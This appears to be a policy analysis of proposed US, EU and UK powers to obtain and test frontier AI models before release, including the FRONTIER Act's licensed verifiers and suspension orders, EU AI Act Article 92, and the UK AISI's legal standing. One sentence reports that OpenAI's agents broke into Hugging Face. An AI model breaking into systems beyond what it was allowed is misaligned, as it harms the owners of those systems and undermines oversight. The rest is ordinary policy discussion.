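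Under the bill's confidentiality provision, no federal, state, local or tribal government could regulate an activity using information about it that a company had given the centre. Lawyers could dispute whether this covers the centre's own test results. If it does, a test showing that a model is dangerous could not support an order against its developer.

The House Science Committee approved the bill 29–0 in June, and the American Institute of Physics page *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) lists no later step. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached a vote of the full House by 17 September. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed both chambers by then has to start again.

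The US Congress' *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) is the Senate's version of the same approach. Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, introduced it on 26 February. It would establish the centre at NIST, along with a consortium of outside organisations and a seven-year programme of testbeds (shared facilities for trying out AI systems). Agencies could pay to use the Energy Department's laboratories. The bill would mainly improve measurement, by giving testers better equipment and common standards, and would do nothing for access to models. congress.wiki (2026), an unofficial tracker, showed no progress on the bill by May. If it is still in committee, it has almost no chance of becoming law on its own before the session ends.

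### Licensed private auditors

The draft Great American AI Act, which Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published in June, would make CAISI something close to a regulator. The centre would leave NIST but stay in the Commerce Department, and it would license private auditors called independent verification organisations. Every developer with revenues above $500 million would have to hire one, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

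Most Democrats opposed the draft's clause overriding state AI laws, and the conservative Republican Chip Roy called federal pre-emption a "non-starter". In July the two sponsors moved the part on frontier models into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. This bill puts a new under secretary of commerce for AI security in charge of the licensing. The summary by Rep. Trahan's office, *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), describes no role for CAISI.

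Its duties grow with the size of the developer. The money thresholds cover the previous three years.

| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | A model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Publish a report with each new model, and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Also over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a risk framework, register, and pay for a yearly audit |
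| Very large | Also over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed verifier for continuing assessment |

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the verifier ask for access to unredacted records, systems and staff. At least every six months, the verifier would send a report to the company and the under secretary at the same time. The company would then have 14 days to explain what it would fix, and the verifier would have seven more days to judge whether that was enough. A company that refused access could be fined up to $1 million a day, or $365 million over a year.

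If the verifier found an "imminent catastrophic risk", it would have 72 hours to refer the model to the commerce secretary. The bill defines such a risk as a present or impending danger that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The secretary could then suspend the model's release, its further development or its use inside the company. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, unless the secretary made a fresh finding. The secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing, and the company could appeal to the courts.

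These limits would have made Lutnick's June order harder to issue on safety grounds. Amazon's trick had exposed some software flaws, and officials would have had to show in writing how that threatened harm on such a scale. But the FRONTIER Act would be the exclusive route only for restrictions based on imminent catastrophic risk. Lutnick's letter instead cited the danger that foreign military intelligence would use the models, and a future secretary could probably still give that reason under export law.

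Rep. Trahan's office (2026) argues that private verifiers are "inherently more agile than a federal regulator" and can use the same kinds of technology as the labs. Fathom, an advocacy group for independent verification, welcomed the bill as a blueprint for a competitive market. Private firms can pay more than CAISI does. But they would depend on the companies they judge, because each developer would choose its own verifier, and a firm known for harsh reports might struggle to find clients. Credit-rating agencies had the same problem before the 2008 financial crisis. Under the bill, officials would check verifiers' funding and revoke the licences of those that performed badly, and Congress would get a yearly report on their independence. Victims of a disaster could sue a verifier only if they proved wilful misconduct.

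The duty to hire a verifier would also not begin until a year after the under secretary licenses one with spare capacity. If the rules take 180 days, that is at least 18 months after the bill becomes law, and later if few firms qualify. METR and Apollo Research have relevant experience, but METR sometimes needs companies' consent to publish, and officials would have to decide whether it is independent enough.

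This bill would give the government more information than it has now, though mostly through reports. Verifiers would mainly assess a company's risk framework, monitoring and precautions, on a six-month cycle that would not follow each model release. Someone would still have to produce the evidence they interpret, using hacking ranges and biology tests. Only governments can check some of that evidence against classified knowledge, so CAISI would still have work that a verifier could not do.

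The bill would also displace some state laws by barring states from imposing their own requirements on audits, incident reports and transparency for catastrophic risk. This clause is aimed at statutes in California, New York and Illinois. State attorneys general could help enforce the federal rules, but if the federal under secretary proved timid, states could not go further.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. The House sent the bill to two committees on 23 July, and LegiScan had recorded no further action by September. In July, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that Congress might do nothing until a frightening event suddenly created interest in a stronger CAISI. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that month, and two months later the House still had not voted on any of the bills.

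### What the European Commission can demand

The EU has a power that Britain and the United States are still debating. Under Article 92 of its AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether a company is obeying the law, if the company's documents are not enough to determine this, or to investigate a risk that could affect the whole EU. The Commission can demand access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint outside experts to do the testing. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require a company to restrict or withdraw a model. These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026.

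It is unclear whether the Commission has used Article 92 yet. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, got access to Mythos 5 through months of talks with Anthropic. Much of that negotiation probably took place before August, so it is a poor guide to how companies will respond to a formal demand.

The power is also weaker before a launch, because the Act largely excludes research and testing that take place before a model goes on the market. A British copy of Article 92 might not have given AISI access to Mythos 5.1 in September. For models already on sale in Britain, it could have let AISI demand reduced-safeguard versions and technical details that ordinary customers never see.

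Europe's experience partly supports Reynolds. In 2024 Meta withheld its image-reading Llama models from the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation, though much of that dispute concerned data protection. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still sell their models in Europe under the Act. The EU is also a much larger market than Britain, so companies have more reason to accept its rules.

### A statutory footing for AISI

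Before the 2024 election, Labour promised binding rules for the handful of companies building the most powerful models. That November, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the voluntary agreements were working but needed legal force. Tech Monitor reported that his planned bill would also have made AISI an arm's-length body, separate from his department. By October 2025 the government was less eager. When a peer asked whether AISI would gain binding regulatory functions, Baroness Lloyd said for the government that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. The King's Speech of May 2026, which set out the next session's legislation, contained no AI bill, according to IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*.

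A statutory footing could mean no more than Kyle's plan to make AISI an arm's-length body. Parliament would define AISI's job and protect its independence, and ministers could no longer redirect it on their own, as Kyle did when he renamed it in 2025. Companies could still refuse to give AISI a model unless the law also required them to provide access. A power to stop a release would give the government a new way to act on AISI's findings. Parliament would be wise to give that power to a minister or a regulator, so that AISI could keep working with companies as an adviser.

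Pressure for those stronger versions grew in the autumn. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, lists ten gaps in Britain's rules, including the lack of statutory powers for model access, of independent checks on companies' safety claims, and of a power to stop. By convention the government replies to such reports within two months, so its formal reply is due in mid-January 2027.

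On 12 October the government announced a package of defences in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Muncaster's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (2026) reported that the plans included changes to legislation. Within days ministers proposed a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026), the clause would give them broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. If Parliament passes it in that form, Britain will have a compulsory power of access without having passed an AI law. Smith criticises the clause and does not say whether "platforms" would include unreleased models.

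The clause seems to conflict with what Reynolds said in December. He may have been ruling out only a general AI law, leaving room for a narrower power in a cybersecurity law, or ministers may disagree. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, described a government struggling to decide how far rules should go and which risks they should address. In early December, AISI therefore still has no statute of its own and no power to demand a model, as in 2023.

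A British legal power would be easiest to use on Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters and many of its researchers in London. Anthropic and OpenAI have British offices and customers, but their models and most of their staff are elsewhere. AISI also has reasons to be careful about such a power. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) says that the institute keeps Britain in touch with American and Chinese developers and is on a "delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. If companies came to see it as part of a regulator, its testers might learn less from the conversations that now help them get the best performance out of a model.

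### Relying less on pre-release testing

Cavanaugh and Camilleri draw a different lesson from September. Since AISI can no longer count on early access, they want it to focus less on testing before release and more on building up Britain's assurance industry, the firms that check AI systems for customers and regulators. AISI would keep Inspect free and well maintained, so that new firms could start with the same tools as the institute. It would also help define what a firm must be able to do before it checks AI used in, for example, the power grid. The UK Accreditation Service, which already vets testing laboratories, could then certify the firms that qualify.

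The government could support this through its purchasing. A department that buys an AI system can require the seller to let a certified British firm test it, and a company that wants the contract will usually agree. This is a form of compulsion that needs no new law. It covers only products the government buys, and only once they are on sale, so it would not have given Britain an early warning about Mythos.

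Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite a government estimate that the industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030 with the right support. The industry now adds just over £1 billion a year to the economy, so the estimate looks optimistic. They also want AISI to research neglected problems, such as how to identify and trace the actions of AI agents. They concede that ministers would have to widen AISI's remit, and that its technical staff could easily be overstretched.

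Their plan would improve measurement and interpretation, because more people could run sound tests and more customers could understand the results. It would do little for access to the newest models, because private firms also need a developer's permission to test an unreleased model. AISI's most useful findings about safeguards came from versions and information that customers do not get. If AISI switched entirely to building an assurance industry, it would give up the work for which it is hardest to replace. Building one alongside its current work would give Britain more to fall back on the next time Washington objected.

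### Evidence under the 2026 order

In October the Federation of American Scientists published proposals that the US administration could adopt without waiting for Congress. In one, Mingyan Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres to check the NSA's secret hacking benchmark. The process would follow FedRAMP, the government's scheme for approving cloud services, in which outside assessors test a service and officials make the final decision.

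The centres are less independent of the NSA than of the developers. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which funds most of the centres Liu names. One of them, the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses, works mainly for the NSA. Assessors at these centres would catch technical errors, but they might hesitate to call a client's benchmark useless. CAISI, which is part of a different department, could review the work with less at stake.

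Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for the "trusted partners" who receive a new model early, based on what each organisation does. The administration has published none. The criteria would let hospitals, banks and power companies find out whether they could get a model in time to repair their systems, and would settle whether a foreign government's institute, such as AISI, can qualify. Checking the benchmark would make the measurement more trustworthy. Neither proposal would oblige a developer to submit a model, so neither would change what the government sees.
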